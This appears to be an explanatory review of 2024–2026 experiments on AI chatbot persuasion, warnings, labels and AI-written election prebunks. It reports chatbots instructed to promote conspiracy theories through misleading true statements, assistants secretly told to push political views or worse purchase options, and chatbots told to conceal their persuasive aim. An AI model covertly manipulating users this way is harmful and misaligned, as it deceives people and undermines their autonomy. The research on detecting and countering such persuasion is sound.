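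Fact-checking, the obvious alternative, takes too long. At 30 seconds per claim, checking 37 claims would take more than 18 minutes, longer than the typical conversation. People also don't seem to notice which conversations need checking. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

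Chatbots can use the same method to spread conspiracy theories. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned the participant to a chatbot with instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. These are the average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100:

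| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In most rows, the chatbots were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. This is a problem for programs that teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, because "conspiracy theories" is one of the six techniques on van der Linden's list. These participants had already recognised the technique when they chose the claim as an example of a conspiracy theory, and they still came to believe it more.

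Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it then often refused or ended up arguing against the theory. But a conversation can mislead people with mostly true statements. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by about 11 points. Costello's team calls this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot might mention a real government cover-up and leave the participant to conclude that another is likely, so a line-by-line fact-check could find no errors.

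Some results were encouraging. GPT-5.2, which the researchers also tested, mostly didn't follow instructions to promote a theory and lowered belief by 14.0 points. Debunking was more likely than promotion to produce very large changes, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points in the first experiment, compared with 7% for promotion. After the conversations promoting a theory in that experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot refuted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up below where it had started, but outside an experiment nobody is in place to provide that correction.

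Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the chatbot debunked the theory, the proportion who would probably have shared a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points. Many people were therefore still reluctant to support a conspiracy theory in public, even after a chatbot had made them more sympathetic to it.

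### From opinions to actions

Chatbots' effects on opinions also differed from their effects on actions in experiments on petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. A conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

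The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither figure is precise. With only eight strategies, the true correlation in the second experiment could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The contrast is clearer for the instruction to give facts about the issue, which was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

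Further analysis suggests this is because the chatbots mostly changed the attitudes of people who didn't already support the petition, but mostly got signatures from people who did. Supporters don't need convincing, only a push to open the page and fill in their details. A lesson that makes people harder to convince may do nothing to protect supporters from that push, and a test of attitudes wouldn't show that the push had worked.

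The fourth experiment with expert persuaders measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found no such effect. Participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, discussed it with another person, or got no advice. They rated the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations were similar in all three groups. The two results may be compatible, since Save the Children's chatbot was instructed to raise money, while an adviser need not push everyone to give more. They do show that people's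 ratings of how convincing a chatbot is do not reliably predict what they will do.

### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their attitudes five to ten months after their conversations, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra donations didn't last either. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the chatbot donated no more than the control group.

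More of the effect survives over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, although the models and issues were different. So one conversation can plausibly influence a vote a few weeks later, but will have little effect on a vote the following year. The effect of regular conversations is unknown. Their effects might add up, or people might get tired of the subject.

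### When nobody asks to talk about politics

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments to take part in the conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. It cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, which is cheaper than the roughly $100 for traditional methods, but not dramatically so.

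Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to the more dramatic predictions but weaker evidence against modest effects, because a campaign that moved 1% of voters would be nearly impossible to detect without an experiment. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the laboratory results hold outside the lab, but thinks AI's persuasive abilities are much harder to measure than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

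The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Velez and colleagues, who gave 3,160 registered voters an AI assistant to use for whatever they liked. After participants had four weeks to get used to it, the researchers secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against their users' views on a universal basic income. The assistants were to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.

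After eight weeks, this stealth persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that extended to zero. A single overt conversation at the end of the study shifted other participants' attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no vote, the estimated shifts were 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the overt conversation.

The assistant rarely got a chance to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the treated participants had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the result, though. Among people who saw the arguments because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose habits gave the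 assistant more openings had more than twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions shifted no more. A passing remark seems to be a weak form of persuasion. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately, while many of the stealth remarks were weeks old. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in 2025, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still roughly four times the stealth effect.

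Participants with the secretly instructed assistant were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that made its assistant push harder would presumably annoy more users and attract more attention. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch such a company by regularly sending its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers had become more political.

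A tiny effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If a quarter of voters used the same secretly instructed assistant and it had an effect of 1 percentage point on them, the overall result would shift by 0.25 points. An overt chatbot with an effect of 21 points would have to talk to about 1.2% of all voters to match that. Either could decide a very close referendum, although the estimate for the secretly instructed assistant is so uncertain that its real effect could be zero.

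### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues studied one issue, which they chose because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about money and work. They expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues. Participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably gave the assistant more opportunities to persuade them than it would normally have. But participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more careful. The researchers also gave the assistant only a restrained instruction, without the extra training that made some models more persuasive in 2025.

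An AI with a hidden aim doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise a subject when the user asks about it first. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones, and at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful.

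Few people ask chatbots for voting advice. Velez's team cites figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. If more people start asking for such advice, the small effect of stealth persuasion will become a less useful guide to the risk.

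The assistant was also a work tool that people had used for only a few weeks, and their average trust in it before the secret instruction was 3.4 out of 5. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for a year might take its opinions more seriously. In the experiment, the effect was larger among participants who trusted the assistant (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

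Two other methods don't need secret instructions. A campaign could fill the web with pages that chatbots then find and cite. It could also run thousands of AI accounts that argue with people on social media and agree with one another, so that an unpopular opinion looks widely shared. The second method is the band wagon device, which pupils in 1938 would have recognised if they had known the crowd was fake.

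## Do warnings and AI-literacy lessons weaken a persuasive chatbot?

In most of those experiments, participants had no preparation for a persuasive chatbot. Researchers have since tested whether a short warning, a label or a lesson about how AI systems work makes people harder to persuade. An app could show a warning at the moment someone needs it, which a school course can't do.

### A warning just before the conversation

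Orchinik and Rand tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives other than informing people. They also read that someone can "prompt" a model to persuade or manipulate, and that its answers may stress one side of an issue. The warning didn't mention the topic they were about to discuss.

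In the housing experiment, GPT-4.1 used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The outcome was the average of four attitude questions and a choice between two charities, one opposing gentrification and one supporting zoning reform. People who had read the warning ended up 1.81 points less favorable to the chatbot's position on this 100-point scale than people who hadn't.

In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some read the general warning, and others read the same warning plus which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, which just missed statistical significance, and the specific one by 3.50. The difference could easily be due to chance. This isn't very surprising, since the chatbot's first message usually makes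 its side obvious, and the conversation began before anyone had time to prepare arguments.

The warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. This doesn't show that the warnings block only bad arguments, because someone can trust AI as much as before and still reject a correct answer in the next conversation.

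### A half or a quarter?

Orchinik and Rand's main result is that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. But they also report an average reduction of 2.06 points, and people who saw no warning changed by an average of 8.42 points. Dividing 2.06 by 8.42 gives a reduction of only 24%.

The figures differ because they are averages with different weights. To get 48%, the researchers split their data into 32 comparisons, two from the housing experiment and 30 from the other (15 topics with two warnings each). They divided the warning's effect in each comparison by the change among people without a warning, then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To get 2.06, they averaged the effects in points. The housing experiment had far more people per comparison, so it probably counts for most of that average, whereas the two experiments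 seem to count more equally in the 8.42.

Suppose a chatbot moves people by 4 points in a large experiment and 12 points in a small one, and a warning halves both effects. If the experiments count equally, the average effect without a warning is 8 points. But if the reductions are averaged with 95% of the weight on the large experiment, the result is only 2.2 points. Dividing 2.2 by 8 gives a reduction of 28%, even though the warning halved persuasion in both experiments.

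The 48% could be right, but it may be too high. The second experiment had only about 27 people per group on each topic, so on some topics the people without a warning will have moved unusually far by chance. On those topics, the warning looks more effective and the percentage looks more precise, so those topics count for more in the average.

The 24% figure probably understates the warning's effect. The 8.42 points are a before-and-after change, so they include any drift towards the middle of the scale, which a warning can't prevent. If drift made up 2 of those points, the chatbot's own effect was 6.42 points and the warning removed 32% of it. Comparison with a group that discussed an unrelated subject would have shown the size of the drift, but neither experiment had such a group.

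"Between a quarter and a half" is therefore a fair summary. The reduction in points is more reliable than either percentage, because drift doesn't affect it.

### Revealing the instructions

There is better evidence for a reduction of about half from a British experiment with a more explicit warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. These were the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

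| What people saw before and during the conversation | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +12.6 |
| A label stating that the chatbot was an AI | +13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | +6.3 |

The last group read which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. A banner stayed on screen during the chat to remind them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

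The chatbot argued for its assigned policy regardless of the participant's view, and average support started at about 50. Drift towards the middle should therefore roughly cancel out, so these before-and-after changes are a better basis for a percentage than Orchinik and Rand's. But the researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive. The disclosure also combined the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

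People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded. This problem affects nearly every trial of a warning. In the British experiment, people who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their heads, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but that could reflect the same reluctance.

### Why "written by AI" does so little

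Nearly everyone who saw the British label remembered it, so they hadn't missed it. A more likely explanation is that it gave them no new information, since 98–99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

But labels also fail when they do tell people something new. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. A third group was told nothing about the author, and only 31% of that group thought an AI had written the message.

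The messages raised support by about 9.7 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. People don't seem to discount an argument merely because a machine produced it, so a label is also unlikely to do much harm to honest uses of AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

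Some earlier research had suggested a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than a human. It also mentions studies in which the reduction was small. These results may conflict because asking people how persuasive an argument seems isn't the same as measuring whether it changes their minds.

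Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. These trials suggest that the rule won't make chatbots much less persuasive, though it may be useful for other reasons. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add a duty to disclose the chatbot's aim and instructions, similar to the existing European rule that political advertisements must name their sponsor. They note that a campaign could lie about its instructions, so the disclosures would need to be binding and open to audit.

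### When a warning blocks a correction

In the experiments so far, the chatbots argued about contested policies, where it's hard to say whether people were better or worse off for changing their minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a chatbot that was trying to correct a mistake. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes means one less job for a citizen. ChatGPT then had three rounds to change their minds, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful and not to invent evidence.

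Before talking to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held, some people read that its training material leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who read no message, 0.93 among those who read only about the training material, and 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The two messages therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely gave up the mistaken belief was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the one that included Altman.

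The researchers had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which participant argued more. People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, but weren't more dismissive. McGuire hoped inoculated people would respond in roughly this way, but here it helped them keep beliefs that most economists think are wrong. These readers' trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, and they were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again.

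The messages contained only true statements, but the researchers chose different ones for each party. Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The Institute called this technique card stacking. A politician could likewise select true statements to persuade supporters to ignore an accurate chatbot.

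People may also hold a chatbot's known weaknesses against it only when they dislike its answer. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants expected an automated fact-checker to be right only about 70% of the time. After it corrected a false claim, their belief in the claim still depended strongly on their earlier views. The researchers suggest that the fact-checker's imperfect accuracy gave people an easy excuse to disregard unwelcome corrections.

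How much this matters depends on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 conversations a chatbot moves someone 10 points towards an accurate belief, and in the other five it moves them 10 points away. The net gain in accuracy is 900 points. A warning that halves every effect reduces that gain to 450. If people see the warning only before the five misleading conversations, the gain rises from 900 to 925.

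It would therefore help to save warnings for chatbots whose operators have told them to persuade. But some of those operators will be health agencies with accurate information, and a dishonest operator will leave the warning out. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge the difficulty and call for research on whether warnings can make people more discerning instead of generally sceptical. Testing this would require giving the same warning before honest and misleading conversations on the same subject, then measuring whether it reduces persuasion more in the misleading ones.

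### Playing the part of a language model

A small trial of LLMimic, the role-playing lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, comes closest to such a test. For about 15 minutes, the player acts as a language model in training. She predicts the next word in a sentence, imitates model answers, and then chooses between two acceptable replies to earn a higher reward. The lesson includes examples of manipulative text and persuasive messages about losing weight. The comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

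All 274 participants then met one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels and gave some of them a "featured" label. These are the percentages of people who paid or chose the hotel that the chatbot was promoting:

| Chatbot | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% of 54 people | 69.2% of 52 |
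| Request for money | 32.4% of 34 | 26.2% of 42 |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% of 45 | 44.7% of 47 |
| All three | 59.4% of 133 | 48.2% of 141 |

The researchers report that the lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. The share of people persuaded fell by only about a fifth, or 11 percentage points. The margin of error is very wide, from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, and the effect wasn't statistically significant for any of the three chatbots separately.

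The lesson raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. But people with higher scores weren't noticeably harder to persuade, so the increase doesn't explain the result. Two of the ten questions asked whether people notice AI influencing their decisions and can prevent it, and those answers hardly changed. Perhaps the lesson made people pay closer attention to what a chatbot was doing without making them feel more resistant. The overall effect could also be partly luck, given the size of the trial. Either way, an increase in self-rated AI literacy isn't yet evidence that a course protects anyone.

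The lesson weakened the charity appeal about as much as the request for money (6.7 points against 6.2). The researchers accept that it seems to build a general resistance that also applies to legitimate persuasion. They find some signs of discernment in the amounts paid. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave the charity more than the comparison group did (an average of $72 against $63) and gave the other chatbot less ($43 against $61). However, only 11 people in each group paid the other chatbot, and participants knew they would not be spending real money.

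### A warning that made no difference

Warning people that an AI is biased doesn't always help. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people. Participants wrote a short essay on a debatable issue while an AI writing assistant suggested phrases that favoured one side, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

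In the first experiment, attitudes towards standardised testing shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and hadn't influenced them.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their views.

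People read both warnings just before the task, so timing doesn't easily explain why this one failed when Orchinik and Rand's worked. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a reminder beside each biased suggestion. That may help, but Orchinik and Rand's chatbot warning worked without one.

What people learn from a warning seems to matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral, and it had no effect. Like Orchinik and Rand's warning, the notice didn't name a side, but it reassured people that companies work to reduce bias and advised them to treat the answers as "helpful tools". Orchinik and Rand's participants read that someone may have set up the chatbot to manipulate them. That gives people a reason to argue back, not just to be a little cautious as they would with an imperfect tool. The persuasion knowledge model would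 predict this difference.

The task probably matters too. In a conversation, the chatbot makes arguments and the user can dispute them. A writing assistant offers phrases for the user's own essay, so the user has no obvious opponent. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written or infer their opinions from it. One side's arguments may also be fresher in their minds, which best explains why some people shifted without accepting any suggestions. A warning about bias would do little to stop any of these processes.

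The experiments compared here also differed in their models, topics and participants. Only the British trial compared an AI label with a disclosure of intent under the same conditions. Giving Orchinik and Rand's exact warning to users of a biased writing assistant would be an easy way to test whether the task or the wording makes the difference.

### Delay, habit and a chatbot that answers back

In the chatbot trials, people read the warning or took the lesson shortly before the conversation and answered the final questions soon after it. Nobody knows whether a warning given a month before the conversation would still help. The benefit may also shrink after the conversation, because persuasion by chatbots fades. If the chatbot's effect fades equally in warned and unwarned people, and 40% of it remains after a month, as it did with GPT-4o in 2025, the 2.06 points that Orchinik and Rand's warnings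 prevented would shrink to about 0.8.

Repeated warnings might help people remember the idea, as boosters do for lessons about manipulation techniques. But people who see the same banner every day may stop reading it, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr name as a limitation of their result. The trials showed each person a warning for a single conversation, so they can't show whether repetition helps or hurts.

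Warnings might protect more people outside experiments, because someone who learns that a campaign's chatbot is meant to change her mind can close the chat. Paid participants have a reason to stay, and in the British trial only five of the 1,025 people who reached a label or disclosure left while it was on the screen.

The trials also provide little evidence about actions. Orchinik and Rand included a choice between charities as only one of the five questions in their housing scale. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations in which people felt they learned the most changed attitudes the most but didn't produce more signatures. Making people question a chatbot's facts may therefore not reduce signatures. None of the chatbot trials involved the kind of stealth persuasion that Velez and colleagues studied.

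Longer AI courses have even less evidence behind them. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes courses in which students experience AI failures, such as invented citations and flattering agreement, and learn when to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert. He argues that only telling people about such failures is too weak, much like the supportive messages in McGuire's experiment. His evidence is informal observations from teaching, and he describes the idea as untested. Orchinik and Rand's results count somewhat against his argument, since four sentences with no practice reduced persuasion. Practice could still matter for protection that must last longer than one conversation.

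Perhaps the most important missing test is of a chatbot that responds to the warning. In the British trial, the researchers gave the chatbot no information about what people had read and instructed it to conceal its aim. A real campaign would know which warning the law required and could train its chatbot to deal with it. The chatbot might agree that caution is sensible, admit that it is arguing for one side, present the best opposing argument and then answer it. People might find this honesty reassuring and become easier to persuade than if they had seen no warning. Researchers could test this by adding a group to the British experiment whose chatbot can read the disclosure and is instructed to overcome it.

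## Can AI help defenders prebunk at the scale required?

Each rumour needs a new factual prebunk, unlike a warning about a chatbot's instructions, which doesn't have to be rewritten every time. Language models can now do most of that writing. How much this helps depends on how well factual prebunks work, and the best benchmark is a set of trials with human-written ones.

### Election facts from human writers

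In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of answering false claims of election fraud. Their US prebunk explained how officials protect mail ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter rolls. They adapted it from the website of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency, and added a forewarning about groups that use misleading tactics. The other method was a correction from "credible sources", meaning people who spoke against their own side's interest, such as Republican judges and governors who accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020. A placebo group read about topics like cooking sauces. The Brazilian version used material from the country's electoral court and statements by allies of Jair Bolsonaro, the defeated president.

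| Experiment and outcome | Placebo | Credible sources | Prebunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October–November 2022 (3,772 people): Biden rightfully won | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| The same, Republicans only | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazil, February 2023 (2,949 people): confident in the 2022 vote count | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| The same: believe false statements about the election | 29.4% | 27.3% | 23.6% |

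Prebunking and credible sources both worked, often best on the people who most believed claims of fraud. In Brazil, the prebunk improved every outcome the researchers measured, while the credible sources had less consistent effects.

It is less clear how long the effects last. The researchers surveyed the Americans again in December 2022, when 77% of them returned, and in January 2023, when 54% did. In December, people who had read the prebunk still thought fraud had been less common in 2020 than the placebo group did. Most other effects were no longer detectable, but they hadn't measurably shrunk either. The Brazilians answered only one survey.

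In January 2023 the team also tested the prebunk with and without its forewarning on the remaining 2,030 Americans. Belief in false statements was 19.5% in the placebo group, 12.3% in the group that got the prebunk with the forewarning and 10.6% in the group that got it without. For confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud, only the version without the forewarning clearly beat the placebo. Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts produced the effect. But when they compared the two versions directly, the difference was significant for only one of those six outcomes, so it's safer to say that the forewarning didn't help than that it did harm. This fits the older meta-analysis, in which greater threat didn't produce more resistance.

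These participants had to stay on an article for at least ten seconds and reread it if they failed a question about it. The researchers also didn't show them new misinformation afterwards, so the trials measured whether the facts corrected beliefs they already held.

Chun, Durbin and colleagues, in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, tested inoculation against new misinformation. They taught half of 3,007 Americans about "fake experts", people presented as authorities in a field where they have no expertise. When participants chose one of four climate headlines to read, 73.4% of the inoculated group picked a reliable one, compared with 63.6% of the others. For headlines about genetically modified food, the figures were 61.3% and 57.3%. The lesson worked almost entirely by putting people off the unreliable headlines. It also put them off an accurate headline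 citing 90 Nobel laureates, perhaps because they suspected the laureates of being fake experts too.

Participants then read a misleading petition about one of the two subjects, which made their beliefs less accurate whether or not they had been inoculated. The harm was about 40% smaller in the inoculated group on both subjects, but the margins of error run from no protection to complete protection. Chun and colleagues conclude that inoculation failed to neutralise the misinformation, which is correct if "neutralise" means removing all of the harm.

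### Prebunks from a language model

The ElectionBot project tried to automate this kind of writing. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) gave a language model an article promoting an election rumour, official CISA facts, and instructions to write a prebunk. They revised the instructions until the prebunk needed no more editing, then reused them for other rumours. Getting the model to weaken a false claim without repeating it word for word "took a lot of iteration", Linegar says in Caltech's *Using AI to thwart election misinformation*.

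Before the 2024 election, 4,293 registered voters read either a prebunk or an article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting one of five rumours, such as hacked voting systems. The rumours came from the right-wing site Breitbart, according to Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people without a prebunk and went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those with one. The effect was smaller a week later but still significant. Confidence in the national vote count was also 0.19 points higher with the prebunk, but that difference was no longer significant after a week.

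Prebunks written by a language model did about as well without human review as with it. This is promising for cost, but it doesn't show how AI compares with human writers.

The second ElectionBot experiment tested whether a conversation works better than an article. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the election and surveyed 4,385 of them again the week after. They assigned about 90% to a chatbot running on GPT-4o and the rest to an article with the same information. Half the participants discussed or read about unrelated topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two articles claiming, for example, that non-citizens or dead people were on the voter rolls.

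| Effect of prebunking, in points out of 10 | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the prebunked rumour | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in a rumour on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The effect on confidence may have disappeared partly because Donald Trump won. Republicans suddenly trusted the count much more, which could have hidden an effect of 0.16 points. More surprisingly, the prebunk had a larger effect on the rumour it didn't address than on the one it did. This may be because participants had just read two articles promoting the prebunked rumour and none promoting the other. Alternatively, the prebunk may have made people doubt any complaint about elections. A test that included some true complaints would have helped to separate these explanations.

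Chatting did not work better than reading, although the researchers had predicted it would. In a simple comparison, the article lowered belief in the rumour by 0.66 points and the chatbot lowered it by 0.29. That difference just misses statistical significance, and the comparison is imprecise because only 624 people were assigned to articles. The chatbot had the larger estimated effect on confidence in the vote count, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

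Low engagement probably isn't the only reason the chatbot had a smaller effect than the article. Of the 4,808 participants assigned to the chatbot, 31% sent fewer than three messages, although all of them were members of a survey panel. But even if the chatbot's effect came entirely from the two thirds who engaged with the prebunking conversation, it would have been about 0.43 points among them, still less than the article's. A more likely reason is that the chatbot followed a script and delivered the same information as the article, whereas persuasive chatbots seem to get their advantage by supplying more information.

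### A debate partner and an artificial presenter

MindFort used a less tightly scripted chatbot, which argued the wrong side of a question and pushed users to refute it. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 65 people and analysed data from 61. Each participant completed four lessons on subjects such as dental hygiene and binge drinking, and in each lesson read an essay attacking a true belief. Before reading it, they chatted with the chatbot in one lesson, read a supportive essay in another, wrote refutations in a third and had no preparation in the fourth.

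On McGuire's 15-point scale, the attack lowered certainty by 2.18 points without preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after chatting with the chatbot. The chatbot was clearly better than no preparation, but its advantage over reading and writing wasn't statistically significant. That advantage became significant when the researchers adjusted for how easily each person was swayed without preparation. This is odd, because the adjustment subtracts the same number from each of a person's scores, which can't change the gap between them.

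The figure of 0.50 is also doubtful. Chatting had raised certainty by 0.24 points before the attack, so a fall of 0.50 should have left people about 0.26 below where they started, but the paper reports an overall fall of 1.35. The researchers removed outliers before their analysis, and in the chatbot lesson these may have been the people the attack affected most. A further analysis that accounted for differences between people and topics found no significant benefit from any of the three methods. MindFort is an interesting prototype, but this trial is weak evidence that it protects people.

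AI also makes video cheaper to produce. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, by the extremism research group PERIL, describes two experiments the group ran with 6,092 American adults in total. In the first, some participants watched a short video about "manufactured doubt", the technique of raising misleading questions about settled facts, as Holocaust deniers do. The presenter was either a human or a clearly labeled AI avatar. Viewers liked and trusted the avatar less but learned just as much from it.

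Immediately after watching, 72% of viewers recognised the technique in an unrelated post, compared with 43% of people who had watched nothing. After four and a half weeks, the figures were 75% and 63%. The gap narrowed because the comparison group improved, probably from taking the same kind of test three times. The shortest AI video, about 20 seconds long, taught the technique well, but its effect faded more over time.

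One video, about blaming all Jews for the Israeli government's actions, backfired by making that idea seem slightly more credible to viewers. The same thing happened when PERIL retested the video and when it tried a slightly different script.

### What cheap production doesn't solve

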